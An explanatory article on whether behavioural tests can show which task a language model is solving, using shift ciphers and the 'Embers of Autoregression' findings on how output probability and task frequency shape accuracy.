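# Can behavioural tests reveal which task a language model is solving?

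## What it means to ask which task a network is solving

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers build one by training an artificial neural network, essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers, to predict the next word in passages from the Internet. People then use it for jobs that don't look like prediction, such as translating a letter or writing a program. When its answer is right, the network may have done the job the user intended, or something else that happens to give the same answer in that case. Cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers disagree about how well anyone can distinguish the two from the answers alone.

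A cipher makes the problem small enough to examine closely. In a shift cipher, the sender replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, going back to *a* after *z*. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". A shift of 13 is called rot-13, short for "rotate by 13". Because the alphabet has 26 letters, shifting by 13 twice restores the original, so the same operation encodes and decodes. Internet users have hidden punchlines and puzzle hints in rot-13 since the early 1980s, so the web contains a fair amount of it, but almost nobody writes in rot-12.

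Suppose a model is told to decode "Fgnl urer!" from rot-13 and replies "Stay here!". The reply alone doesn't show which of several methods the model used. It may have applied a general rule, moving each letter back by whatever number the prompt names. It may have used a table of 26 letter pairs, learned from rot-13 text and useless for any other shift. Or it may have used a few of the letters and the word lengths to narrow down the candidates, then chosen the most likely English phrase.

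### Next-word prediction

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023) explains how a network trained to predict words can decode at all.

The network receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. After "I wrote a", a good predictor gives a high probability to "letter" or "book" and a low one to "waffle" or "the". The training procedure then compares this forecast with the word that actually came next, and adjusts the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers, which start out random) so that the same beginning would give that word a higher probability than before. It does this at every position in a vast number of passages. In symbols, for a passage with words w₁, w₂, …, w_T, training pushes up the sum

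log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1}),

which is the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the passage as a whole. The technical name is autoregression, since each prediction depends on the earlier part of the same sequence. To write a reply, the program draws a word from the predicted distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are often whole words but sometimes pieces of words.)

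Other abilities also help a network predict its training text. To predict well what follows "In summary", it has to be able to summarise to some degree, and arithmetic helps it predict what follows "17 + 34 =". Similarly, if a forum post gives a hint in rot-13 and then repeats it in plain English, a network that can decode rot-13 will predict the second half better than one that cannot. The training procedure does not mark this passage as a decoding exercise but treats it like any other text to predict.

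### Four senses of "task"

The word "task" can refer to at least four things here, and much depends on keeping them apart.

| Term | Meaning | In the cipher case |
|---|---|---|
| Training task | The objective for which developers optimised the network | Predicting the next word of Internet text |
| Requested task | What the prompt asks the model to do | Shifting each letter of the message back 13 places |
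| Computed function | The full mapping from inputs to outputs that the network realises, errors included | Every possible coded message, paired with the reply the model would give |
| Algorithm | The steps and representations by which the network produces that mapping | A general shift rule, a letter table, a guess from partial clues, or some mixture |

The training task is part of the network's history. Once training stops, the objective plays no further part and only the parameters remain, much as natural selection shaped a bird's wing but does not hold the bird up. Most chatbots have also been through later stages of training, such as instruction tuning, which adapts a model to human preferences about its replies, so they have several training tasks. McCoy and colleagues analyse only next-word prediction because this phase is by far the longest, and they conjecture that it therefore does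 the most to shape the model.

The requested task, by contrast, does not depend on any network. If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, decoding a shift of n means replacing each letter x with (x − n) mod 26, where "mod 26" means that counting back past 0 continues from 25. A reply is correct if it matches the result of this rule.

The function a network computes need not meet that standard. If a message decodes to "the cat sat on the mut" and a model replies "the cat sat on the mat", the reply is an error on the requested task, but that pairing of message and reply still belongs to the function the network computes. The network produces probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different replies. Researchers can remove most of this variation by always taking the most probable word, as McCoy and colleagues did by setting a parameter called temperature to zero.

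The general rule and the 26-entry table are different algorithms, but they compute the same function on rot-13 messages because they give identical answers to every one. If the inputs also include rot-12 messages, they compute different functions, because the table gives wrong answers for rot-12. "This model solves rot-13" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the model answered correctly on the messages somebody tried, that it would answer correctly on all rot-13 messages, or that it gets its answers by shifting letters.

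### Marr's three levels

Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who worked on vision, distinguished what a system computes from how it does so. He held that fully understanding any information-processing device requires answers at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The top level, which Marr called computational theory, concerns what the device does and why. The cash register adds, and Marr argued that shoppers' ordinary expectations rule out any other operation, such as multiplication. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not change with the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or if the shopper pays for them in two separate piles. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Mathematically, these conditions define addition, so the reason for the calculation determines which calculation it is.

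The next level down is the representation and algorithm. The register might represent prices in Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum passes 9. The bottom level is the physical device. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register, using a pencil instead of transistors. Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, because many algorithms can perform the same computation and the same algorithm can run on very different hardware.

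Marr still gave priority to the top level. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was "like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". But he also thought that behaviour could reveal something about the middle level, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways under difficult conditions. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. When perceptual experiments on people showed that the brain does not use it, they proposed another algorithm but kept their theory of what the brain was computing.

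The scheme is harder to apply to a language model than to a cash register. What engineers built the register to do, what shoppers need from it and the sums it prints all coincide, so it hardly matters which of them one calls "the problem". In a language model, the training task, the requested task and the computed function can all differ. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place the training objective at the computational level because it is one of the few things about a network that people understand well, since people wrote it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) emphasises the symbolic systems, such as natural language, computer code and mathematics, that training leads networks to approximate. On that account, it can be useful to explain a network's behaviour in terms of rules and symbols even if its internal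 workings contain neither. The two descriptions are compatible, since the text that a network has to predict is full of such systems.

Not everyone accepts that Marr's division applies to neural networks. Ku and colleagues note that these networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and that some who use them as models of the mind doubt whether much of human behaviour has a functional explanation.

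### Anderson's account of a problem

Marr leaves open how to specify "the problem" when nobody designed the system and nothing corresponds to the shoppers' rules. The psychologist John Anderson offered a procedure for doing so, which he named rational analysis. By 1988 he had spent 15 years building theories of mental mechanisms, and had come to believe that the experimental findings theorists cited for their preferred mechanisms revealed a good deal about the world people live in but little about what happens inside the head.

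Anderson (1988), in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, sets out six steps for a rational analysis. The researcher specifies the system's goals, models the environment to which it has adapted, and makes minimal assumptions about its computational limits. The researcher then derives the best possible behaviour from these, checks it against experiments, and starts again if the predictions are wrong. All the theoretical content is in the first three steps, which Anderson calls the "framing" of the problem.

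His analysis of human memory shows how much the framing can do. Memory, on this view, resembles a library search, in which the query never completely determines which item the reader wants. The best a system can do is estimate, for each memory, the probability p that the person needs it now. Let C_R be the cost of missing a memory that the person needs, and C_P the cost of retrieving a useless one. The best policy is then to consider memories from the most probable downwards and to stop on reaching one for which

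p × C_R < (1 − p) × C_P.

To estimate p, Anderson needed a model of the environment, specifically of how past use of a piece of information predicts future need for it. Nobody had records of this for people's daily lives, so he borrowed a statistical model of library loans. From it he derived the characteristic curve by which performance improves with practice, and the shape of forgetting, without saying anything about how the brain stores memories. He treated the claim that people behave optimally as a hypothesis to test because, as he pointed out, evolution often fails to optimise. His 1990 book, *The Adaptive Character of Thought*, gave the method its full statement and extended it to categorisation, causal inference and problem solving.

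McCoy and colleagues apply the three-part framing to language models. The goal is the training task, next-word prediction. The environment is the training distribution, meaning the kinds of text the network trains on and how often each occurs. The computational limits are those of the architecture, which for current language models is usually a type of neural network called a Transformer. A language model therefore has to predict the next word of Internet text within the limits of such a network. The requested task is not one of the three parts. Decoding rot-13, for example, is part of the problem only to the extent that the training text includes examples people have posted.

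Rational analysis suits networks better than people in one respect. Critics have long complained that a theorist can invent whatever goal and environment will fit the data. There is less room for this with a language model, because its developers wrote down its objective and its environment is an actual collection of text. But the companies behind many leading models do not release that collection, so outside researchers have to estimate it from public samples of the web.

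### What a benchmark observes, and what an explanation adds

A behavioural benchmark is a fixed set of inputs on which evaluators judge a model by its outputs alone. It covers a very small sample of the function the model computes. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word messages for each cipher shift, though most are gibberish, and McCoy and colleagues tested 100 messages per condition. Evaluators also tend to reduce the results to one accuracy figure, which does not show where the errors fell, so two models that fail on opposite halves of the messages would get the same score.

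A task-level explanation describes which problem a system solves and why, so it implies how the system will handle inputs nobody has tried. We constantly rely on such explanations with people. If someone decodes a single rot-13 message by hand, most of us would expect them to manage rot-12 about as well, and to decode a nonsensical message as readily as a sensible one. One message is thin evidence for this, and we expect it mainly because we already believe that people who can decode rot-13 have grasped the idea of shifting letters. We would need separate evidence to believe the same of a language model.

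Marr complained that early artificial intelligence researchers had treated a working program as a theory of its task. Without an explanation of why the program worked, they often had to run it to find out whether it would handle a new case. Someone who has only a benchmark score for a language model is in much the same position. If they use the model on documents unlike anything in the benchmark, the score alone gives them no reason to expect similar accuracy.

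Explanations of this sort can be too easy to produce, because for any outputs, however strange, one can make up a problem to which they are the perfect solution ("decode rot-13, but correct anything that looks like a misprint"). A problem chosen after the outputs are in predicts nothing by itself. Anderson observed that researchers may be able to verify the assumptions rational analysis makes about goals and environment independently of the behaviour they want to explain, which counts in favour of the approach. The explanation also doesn't have to fit perfectly. Ku and colleagues argue that knowing the ideal solution to a problem helps even with a system that only roughly approximates it, because the departures from the ideal indicate what remains to be explained at the lower levels.

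Researchers disagree about how far behaviour can support a task-level explanation of a language model, and they take broadly three positions. McCoy and colleagues hold that the problem a model was trained to solve predicts which inputs it will handle poorly, even when the requested task involves no chance. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, which is about using such models as theories of the human mind, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue that behaviour alone does not determine the mechanism behind it, since two systems can solve the same task by different algorithms. The third position, which Ku and colleagues describe with the old distinction between competence and performance, is that a model may have the ability a test was meant to measure but fail the test because of how the evaluator phrased the question or scored the answer.

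## The view that the training problem predicts a model's errors

McCoy and colleagues call their method the teleological approach, from *telos*, the Greek word for a goal. The researcher works out what problem a network was trained to solve and what sort of solution that problem favours, then predicts where the network will go wrong when people use it for other tasks. The researcher can make these predictions before anyone has seen an output, which makes it harder to invent a problem that fits the results.

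### Old functions and new uses

Their main analogy is the human back. The mammalian spine evolved for life on four legs, where it runs parallel to the ground. Humans started walking upright fairly recently, and biologists have argued that the resulting strain on the spine makes us prone to lower back pain. The spine's design is puzzling if we consider only how people use it now, but it makes more sense as a structure that evolved for one purpose and then took on another.

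The preprint of *Embers of Autoregression* gives an example of a mismatch of this kind for each of Anderson's three parts of a problem. Back pain comes from a change of goal. The human taste for fatty food illustrates a change of environment, since it was useful when such food was scarce but is harmful now that doughnuts are everywhere. The blind spot in each eye comes from the architecture, because the optic nerve has to leave through the retina and there are no light receptors at that point. McCoy and colleagues expect to find similar quirks in language models. They suggest thinking of a model working on a maths question as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems".

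People already knew about back pain before biologists explained it, so the example doesn't show that this kind of reasoning can predict anything. The preprint's other biological example is better evidence that it can. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later, while the related scrub jays depend much less on buried food. Knowing only this, one would expect nutcrackers to have the better spatial memory, and they do score higher on tests of it. But one couldn't predict how well either species would do.

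Griffiths, one of the five researchers behind the study, had already applied the idea to people. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), he argued that the kind of computational problems human minds have to solve can explain human intelligence and how artificial intelligence may differ from it.

### Testing for what we want

Most evaluations of language models start with something the evaluator wants the model to do, such as pass a law exam, avoid a certain type of error or decode rot-13, and then test whether it does. McCoy and colleagues call this desideratum-focused evaluation. They argue that it can miss weaknesses peculiar to a system because it ignores the nature of that system.

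The obvious way to build a rot-13 benchmark is to encode sentences from real documents and count how many the model decodes correctly. But a model that relies heavily on plausibility could still get a high score, because improbable sentences are rare in real documents. A more careful evaluator might add checks for specific cases, such as punctuation marks or letters that wrap around the end of the alphabet. They probably wouldn't think to check whether accuracy depends on how plausible the message is, because plausibility plays no part in the usual explanation of rot-13.

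Tests borrowed from human psychology and education have a similar gap. Tasks often have one correct answer and many wrong ones, so a model and a person who both do well will look alike. A test designed around human mistakes may also have no items that bring out the mistakes only a model makes.

McCoy and colleagues regard these tests as necessary for finding out whether a model does what its users need, but they want knowledge of the training to guide the choice of what to test. The preprint compares studying a model's training to studying the factory that produced a box instead of the box itself. This approach suits outside researchers, who often can't inspect a commercial model's parameters but know in general terms how its developers trained it.

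Considering the training problem can also change which tasks we expect a model to find hard. If the task is to count the words in a list, most people would expect longer lists to be harder. Someone thinking about next-word prediction would also consider how often people write the correct number, and might predict that a model will find it easier to count 100 words than 59, because people write "100" more often.

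### Why probability should matter when there is only one right answer

The formal argument treats the model's job as choosing the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input).

The input is the same whichever reply the model is considering, so P(input) can't affect the choice. The best output is therefore the one that maximises

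P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor is the likelihood, which in decoding measures how well a candidate message accounts for the coded text. The second is the prior, also called the output probability, which is how probable the candidate is as a piece of text regardless of the question.

If a prompt has many acceptable continuations, the prior naturally influences the choice. In rot-13 there is only one. For example, "chanted" is the only word that becomes "punagrq", so an exact likelihood is 1 for "chanted" and 0 for everything else. Multiplying 0 by any prior still gives 0, so the prior cannot change the answer.

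A network has to learn the likelihood from examples, however, and McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely to learn it perfectly. "Changed" is encoded as "punatrq", which differs from "punagrq" by one letter. A decoder that copied the *g* in "punagrq" without shifting it, but handled the other letters correctly, would get "changed". If the network's estimate gives "changed" even a small likelihood, the prior helps to decide between "changed" and the correct word.

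McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a rot-13 message saying that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and it replied that they "were changed for security reasons". Suppose, to use an invented number, that "changed" is 50 times more likely than "chanted" to appear in that sentence. To find the final odds, we weigh these 50-to-1 odds against the strength of the cipher's evidence for "chanted".

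| Cipher evidence for "chanted" over "changed" | Odds after including the prior | Word the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 1 | 50 ÷ 12, or about 4 to 1 for "changed" | changed |
| 100 to 1 | 100 ÷ 50, or 2 to 1 for "chanted" | chanted |
| Exact decoding | "Changed" has a likelihood of 0, so the 50 plays no part | chanted |

With a prior of this size, the model gets the word right only if the cipher evidence is stronger than 50 to 1.

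Evidence of 12 to 1 is decent decoding, and it would be enough for the right answer if the two words were equally likely as text. If the message had said "changed" and the cipher evidence had favoured that word by 12 to 1, the prior would have favoured it too. The final odds would then have been 600 to 1, so the same imperfect decoder that gets the implausible message wrong would get the plausible one right.

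At the other extreme, a network may have learned so little about a cipher that nearly every candidate has the same likelihood. The prior then almost entirely determines the reply, which should be some common piece of text with little connection to the message. GPT-4 did answer some rot-10 messages with famous quotations. The argument therefore predicts something about the content of the wrong answers as well as their number, which makes it more informative than a general expectation that models will do badly on strange inputs.

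Leaning towards probable text can be helpful. If the writer had meant "changed" and hit the wrong key, most readers would welcome the correction. The correction is an error here because the requested task was to shift the letters, whatever they spelled.

The derivation doesn't require the network to store a likelihood and a prior and multiply them, and McCoy and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that the network does this. They work at Marr's top level, and claim that the network's behaviour will show the patterns expected from a system that did the multiplication, even if the network produces them in some other way. *Bayes in the Age of Intelligent Machines* argues more generally that Bayesian models and neural networks belong to different levels of analysis and complement each other. So failing to find a prior inside the network wouldn't refute the derivation, and a correct prediction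 wouldn't show how the network decodes.

The argument depends most on the assumption that the learned likelihood is imprecise. This is a claim about how well networks learn, and it doesn't follow from the goal of next-word prediction. A predictor that had learned the cipher exactly would write "chanted" even if the sentence were very strange. So the effect should depend on how precisely a model has learned a task, and it could become very small for tasks the model has learned well.

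### Three predictions

McCoy and colleagues derive three effects.

**Output probability.** The argument above implies that models should be more accurate when the correct answer is probable text, even on deterministic tasks, where the input fixes the answer. The effect should be widespread because it requires only some uncertainty about the answer, and neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly 1 to anything.

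**Task frequency.** Models should do better on tasks that are common in the training text than on rare ones of equal complexity. Decoding rot-12 is no more complicated than decoding rot-13, but rot-13 is over 100 times more common in Internet text. A network therefore has much less opportunity to learn the rot-12 likelihood, and its estimate should be noisier. In the invented example, the evidence for "chanted" might be 100 to 1 in rot-13 and 12 to 1 in rot-12. The model would then decode the sentence correctly from rot-13 but incorrectly from rot-12. It would get "changed" right in both, so on these numbers a task's rarity reduces accuracy most when the answer is also improbable.

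**Input probability.** Models should sometimes do better when the input is probable text, because they have had more experience with it. In the preprint's example, a network is more likely to have seen the encoded form of "time" than of "emit". The two words have the same four letters, so a rule that works letter by letter would handle both equally well, but a network that had memorised the encoded forms of whole words could well get "time" right and "emit" wrong.

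McCoy and colleagues expect the third effect, that of input probability, to be the weakest. Input probability should matter only if the task depends on something the network can learn only from that particular input. Birthdays are the extreme case. No rule leads from a name to a date, so a network can't work out a birthday it has never seen. This shouldn't be true of most tasks, because neural networks usually handle new examples well when they resemble ones they have seen. They generalise less well to new tasks, so McCoy and colleagues expect task frequency to have a more regular effect than input probability.

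Rot-13 is useful for comparing the effects of input and output probability, because encoding and decoding are the same operation. Encoding turns ordinary English into what is nearly always gibberish, and decoding turns gibberish back into English. If output probability matters more than input probability, decoding should be easier. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better at decoding. The usual instructions might suggest the opposite result, because people encode by counting forwards through the alphabet and decode by counting backwards, and they have far more practice at reciting it forwards.

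These predictions are less specific to next-word prediction than the phrase "embers of autoregression" suggests. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any system that learns statistically would probably be sensitive to how common a task is. Finding these effects would therefore support the idea that training on the statistics of text affects a model's behaviour, but it couldn't show that next-word prediction in particular was responsible.

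### Harder, but not impossible

McCoy and colleagues make comparative predictions about large language models (LLMs), of the form "for LLMs, X is harder than Y". They state that they are not claiming a model can't do X.

To show that a model can't do a task, an evaluator would have to try every promising way of asking, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. But an evaluator who is comparing a model's performance on two tasks only has to ask about both in the same way. McCoy and colleagues therefore use plain requests, which are the quickest to run, in most of their experiments. They also tried chain-of-thought prompting on shift ciphers, to see whether the same differences would appear, and on a cipher that replaces each letter with its right-hand neighbour on a keyboard. They predicted that models would struggle with the keyboard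 cipher because a network has no keyboard to look at. Since this prediction didn't depend on a comparison with another task, they also gave the models a worked example to follow.

A comparative claim is also harder to refute. McCoy and colleagues say that any setting which yields the predicted difference supports them, even if the model gets everything right under both conditions in other settings. That standard alone would make the theory too hard to refute, since a researcher could keep trying settings until one produced the difference. The preprint also makes a more demanding claim, that models which are not close to perfect on these tasks will show predictable patterns in what is easy and hard for them. A model that made many errors, but no more often on improbable answers or rare tasks, would count against that claim.

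McCoy and colleagues also don't expect a model's goals to explain all its properties, and they note that explanations by purpose have sometimes misled biologists. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out that researchers have failed to predict many of these models' abilities from the objective, data and architecture alone. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) studied o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, in a follow-up called *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* They conclude that a complete teleological analysis has to consider every kind of optimisation a system has been through. Reasoning training favours accuracy on tasks like ciphers, while next-word prediction, which they presume o1 also went through, favours probable text.

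## What the 2023 study tested and found

The 2023 preprint of *Embers of Autoregression* covers two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the version published in PNAS, adds Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0, and replaces rot-2 with rot-12 as the rare cipher compared with rot-13. The main GPT-4 figures are the same in both versions. Newer models have since superseded all five, so the percentages below are a poor guide to how a current model would score.

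### How the study worked

The researchers chose tasks involving unusual text, such as messages in cipher, because they needed tasks that the models would sometimes get wrong. A model with a perfect score makes no errors to compare. They also preferred tasks that one simple rule solves for every input. If a model's accuracy on such a task depends on how plausible the answer is, the rule can't be the reason.

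There were eleven tasks. Besides working with shift ciphers, the models had to:

- convert English to and from Pig Latin, a children's code that turns "frogs" into "ogsfray"
- reverse the order of the words in a sentence
- swap every *a*, *an* or *the* with the word before it
- form acronyms
- count the items in a list
- sort lists
- apply a linear function to a number
- multiply three-digit numbers
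- write in the keyboard cipher
- give the birthdays of public figures

The prompts explained each task in words, and some included a short example. The rot-13 prompt, for instance, gave the shift and showed that "Fgnl urer!" decodes to "Stay here!", so the models didn't have to work out which cipher it was. On the cipher and reversal tasks, a reply counted as correct only if the whole sentence matched, so one wrong letter in a message of about 100 characters scored the same as nonsense. Most conditions had 100 items, but the acronym task had 1,000 per condition and the counting task had 30 for each list length. The temperature was zero throughout.

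For the tasks that use whole sentences, McCoy and colleagues made three sets of different probability. The high-probability sentences came from Global Voices, a news service. They took them from articles less than three weeks old, to reduce the chance that the models had already seen them. To make the medium-probability set, they used a language model called RoBERTa to replace words with unlikely ones of the same length, keeping the sentence grammatical. They then shuffled the words of these sentences, apart from the first and last, to make the low-probability set. One sentence went through the following stages:

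- **High:** "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- **Medium:** "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- **Low:** "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

The researchers estimated probabilities with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. In the rot-13 decoding test, the average log probability of the answer fell from −58 in the high set to −145 in the low set (values closer to zero mean more probable text). The encoded messages hardly differed, at −303 and −307, and the average length was the same. The inputs in the three sets were therefore about equally improbable, and the sets differed mainly in how probable the answers were.

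Task frequency was harder to measure. The researchers searched C4, a large public collection of web text, for phrases that usually accompany a task, such as "Caesar cipher" or "rot-13". They then checked the results by hand to remove false matches, including a gene called ROT2. This gives only a rough estimate of how often a task appeared in the GPT models' training text, because the researchers had no access to that text and a web page can mention a cipher without containing an encoded message.

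The 2023 study tested for significance with logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a correct answer when the others stay the same. The factors usually included the probability and length of both the input and the output. This reduces the risk of, for example, mistaking an effect of sentence length for one of probability.

### Probable and improbable answers

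GPT-4 was more accurate on all five of the following tasks when the correct answer was probable text.

| Task | GPT-4 accuracy, high-probability answers | GPT-4 accuracy, low-probability answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping articles | 83% | 2% |
| Forming acronyms | 76% | 67% |

Reversal is perhaps the most surprising of these, because the prompt contains all the words of the answer and the model only has to copy them in reverse order. When the correct answer began "True, not was totally he pleased", GPT-4 wrote "True, not was he totally pleased", which is slightly closer to English.

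Across all five models, the effect was significant in 23 of the 25 combinations of task and model. One exception was Gemini 1.0 on shift ciphers. It decoded nothing correctly even when the answer was an ordinary sentence, so its accuracy could not fall any lower. Because of this floor effect, the result is not evidence either way. The other was Claude 3 on acronyms, where the probability of the answer made no clear difference (P = 0.38). Acronyms also gave the smallest gap for GPT-4.

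The gap for article swapping is the largest but the hardest to interpret. Swapping a few articles leaves most of a sentence intact, so an improbable answer nearly always comes from an improbable input, and the regression couldn't separate their effects. The preprint therefore adds an experiment in which the models also had to turn good sentences into bad ones. When the task was to swap each article with the word before it, GPT-4 scored 83% if the result was a grammatical sentence and only 5% if it wasn't. When the task was to swap each article with the word after it, the scores were 62% and 57%. The researchers concluded that output probability was the main cause. But the effect was much weaker in the second case, so I would put less weight on article swapping than on reversal or rot-13, where the inputs were well matched.

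In the counting task, output probability is how often people write the number in question. The models counted lists of 1 to 100 words. Their accuracy often jumped at multiples of 10, which people write more often than the numbers around them, rather than declining smoothly as the lists got longer. For every model except Llama 3, accuracy followed the frequency of the number more closely than its size. GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with frequency and 0.70 with size, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly.

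Small numbers are also common, so these correlations can't fully separate the two explanations. The preprint has a better comparison. The researchers picked the 12 numbers that were at least twice as common as each of their four nearest neighbours, and compared accuracy on each number with accuracy on its neighbours. For example, they compared 30 with 28, 29, 31 and 32. The common numbers therefore had the same average size as their neighbours. Both GPT models did much better on the common numbers.

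This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 was better at counting to 30. In one of the preprint's examples, it answered 30 for a list of 30 letters and also for a list of 29. A model that roughly estimated the length and then wrote the nearest common number would answer 30 both times.

### Common and rare versions of a task

Shift ciphers gave the clearest evidence on the effect of task frequency. McCoy and colleagues tested all 25 shifts on the same ordinary sentences. The three most common shifts in C4 are 1, 3 and 13. The obvious choice for explaining how the cipher works is 1, and Julius Caesar used 3. GPT-4 scored 50% or more on these three shifts and under 3% on all the others.

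GPT-4 scored 82% on rot-1 and 76% on rot-3 but only 2% on rot-2. It is hard to attribute the low rot-2 score to the difficulty of the shift, because it is hard to think of a general method of shifting letters that would work for one place and three places but not for two. So when GPT-4 decoded rot-3 correctly under these conditions, it probably wasn't applying a rule that takes the size of the shift as a variable.

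However, frequency doesn't explain all the results. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on rot-1 or rot-3. The preprint suggests the kind of document may matter, since rot-13 appears mostly in forum posts, while rot-1 and rot-3 appear mostly in explanations of ciphers. GPT-4's training text may have contained more of these explanations than C4 does, but nobody outside OpenAI could check this.

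GPT-3.5 scored 21% on rot-13 and zero on every other shift. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which the researchers took as a sign of a more general decoding strategy, but it also did better on rot-13. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 scored too close to zero for a significance test. In decoding, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 all did significantly better on rot-13 than on rot-12. GPT-4 and Claude 3 also did significantly better on rot-13 in encoding, but GPT-3.5 could hardly encode at all.

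The other comparisons paired a common task with a rare one that looked equally complex. The preprint gives these figures for GPT-4:

| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Pig Latin, with the ending *-ay* | 39% | Writing "Boar Etruscan", an invented code with the ending *-uv* | 13% |
| Joining the first letters of words | 76% | Joining the second letters of words | 3% |
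| Calculating (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | Calculating (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sorting words alphabetically | 80% | Sorting words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

All five models were significantly better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order, and at first-letter than at second-letter acronyms. These comparisons depend on the two versions of each task being equally hard. Finding the second letter of a word may be a little harder than finding the first, and working backwards through the alphabet may be awkward for people too. The researchers checked the second possibility by having the models sort numbers. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order. Sorting backwards was therefore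 not a problem in itself, so task frequency better explains the gap for words.

The formula (9/5)x + 32 is common because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The two formulas give different answers for the same inputs, and the common formula's answers might have been more probable as text. The researchers therefore repeated the test with inputs that led to the same answers, rounded to whole numbers. GPT-4 scored 44% on the common formula and 0% on the other. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 also did significantly better on the common formula. Llama 3 was only slightly better on it (P = 0.22), and Gemini 1.0 did badly on both.

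GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improved on the Celsius formula when the prompt mentioned that it was a temperature conversion. The models may have learned the formula as a general rule but applied it more reliably in a familiar context. Or they may have memorised pairs of temperatures, such as 100 and 212, which the word "Celsius" helped them to retrieve. To make memorisation less likely, the researchers used temperatures above 500 degrees that weren't multiples of 10, which people rarely convert, but they acknowledge that this didn't rule it out. The models also improved, though by less, when the added sentence only told them to return an answer based on an input, so part of the gain had nothing to do with temperature.

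Pig Latin allowed a finer comparison, because people disagree about what to do with words that begin with a vowel. "And" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". In the Pile, another public collection of text, the researchers found 68 examples of *-way*, 46 of *-ay*, 26 of *-yay* and 8 of *-hay*. They added a fifth version, *-say*, which didn't appear at all. GPT-4's accuracy at writing the versions that people use ranged from 42% for the most common to 23% for a rare one, even though these versions treat most words the same way. When writing Pig Latin, all the models except Llama 3 were significantly affected by the version used. When decoding it, only Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 were, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

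### Probable and improbable inputs

The researchers had predicted that input probability would matter least, and on most tasks it had little or no effect. They tested this mostly by reversing the earlier tasks, so that the models had to encode ordinary or strange English. In rot-13, GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of the high-probability sentences, 10% of the medium-probability ones and 11% of the low-probability ones, a significant but modest difference. Input probability had no significant effect on either GPT model for reversal or Pig Latin. For acronyms, it had a significant effect on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4.

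The counting results were inconsistent. GPT-3.5 was better at counting letters than emojis, as expected if familiar inputs are easier, but GPT-4 was slightly better at counting emojis. GPT-4 was better at counting common words than rare ones, but GPT-3.5 was slightly better at counting rare words. Most of these differences were very small, and the preprint does not explain the two that were the opposite of what was expected.

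Birthdays were the one task with a large effect. GPT-4 gave the correct date for 99% of the most frequently mentioned people and 23% of the least frequently mentioned, although Wikipedia lists a birthday for all of them. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 9%. The effect was highly significant for all five models and confirms the prediction, though this was the easiest prediction to make.

GPT-4 was more accurate when it had to produce an ordinary sentence than when it was given one to transform. It correctly decoded 51% of rot-13 messages but encoded only 21%, although the same procedure does both. Reversing a sentence also uses the same procedure in both directions, and GPT-4 restored 97% of reversed sentences to normal order but correctly reversed only 86% of normal ones.

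### What the wrong answers looked like

A model might decode only 13% of strange sentences for many reasons, such as losing its place in the alphabet, skipping letters or ignoring the message entirely. Its wrong answers help researchers distinguish these possibilities, particularly if they have predicted the errors in advance.

McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of their ordinary sentences to a similar but implausible one, at most two letters different. They predicted that the models would often restore the original word. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored it more often than they gave the correct answer. In the models' output, "chanted" became "changed", "of their owl" became "of their own", and "otters" became "others". If GPT-4 had slipped by one place in the alphabet on the last letter of "owl", it would have written "owk" or "owm".

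These sentences are also better evidence than the shuffled ones. "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" is both ungrammatical and improbable, and either property could have made it difficult. The sentence about otters is grammatical.

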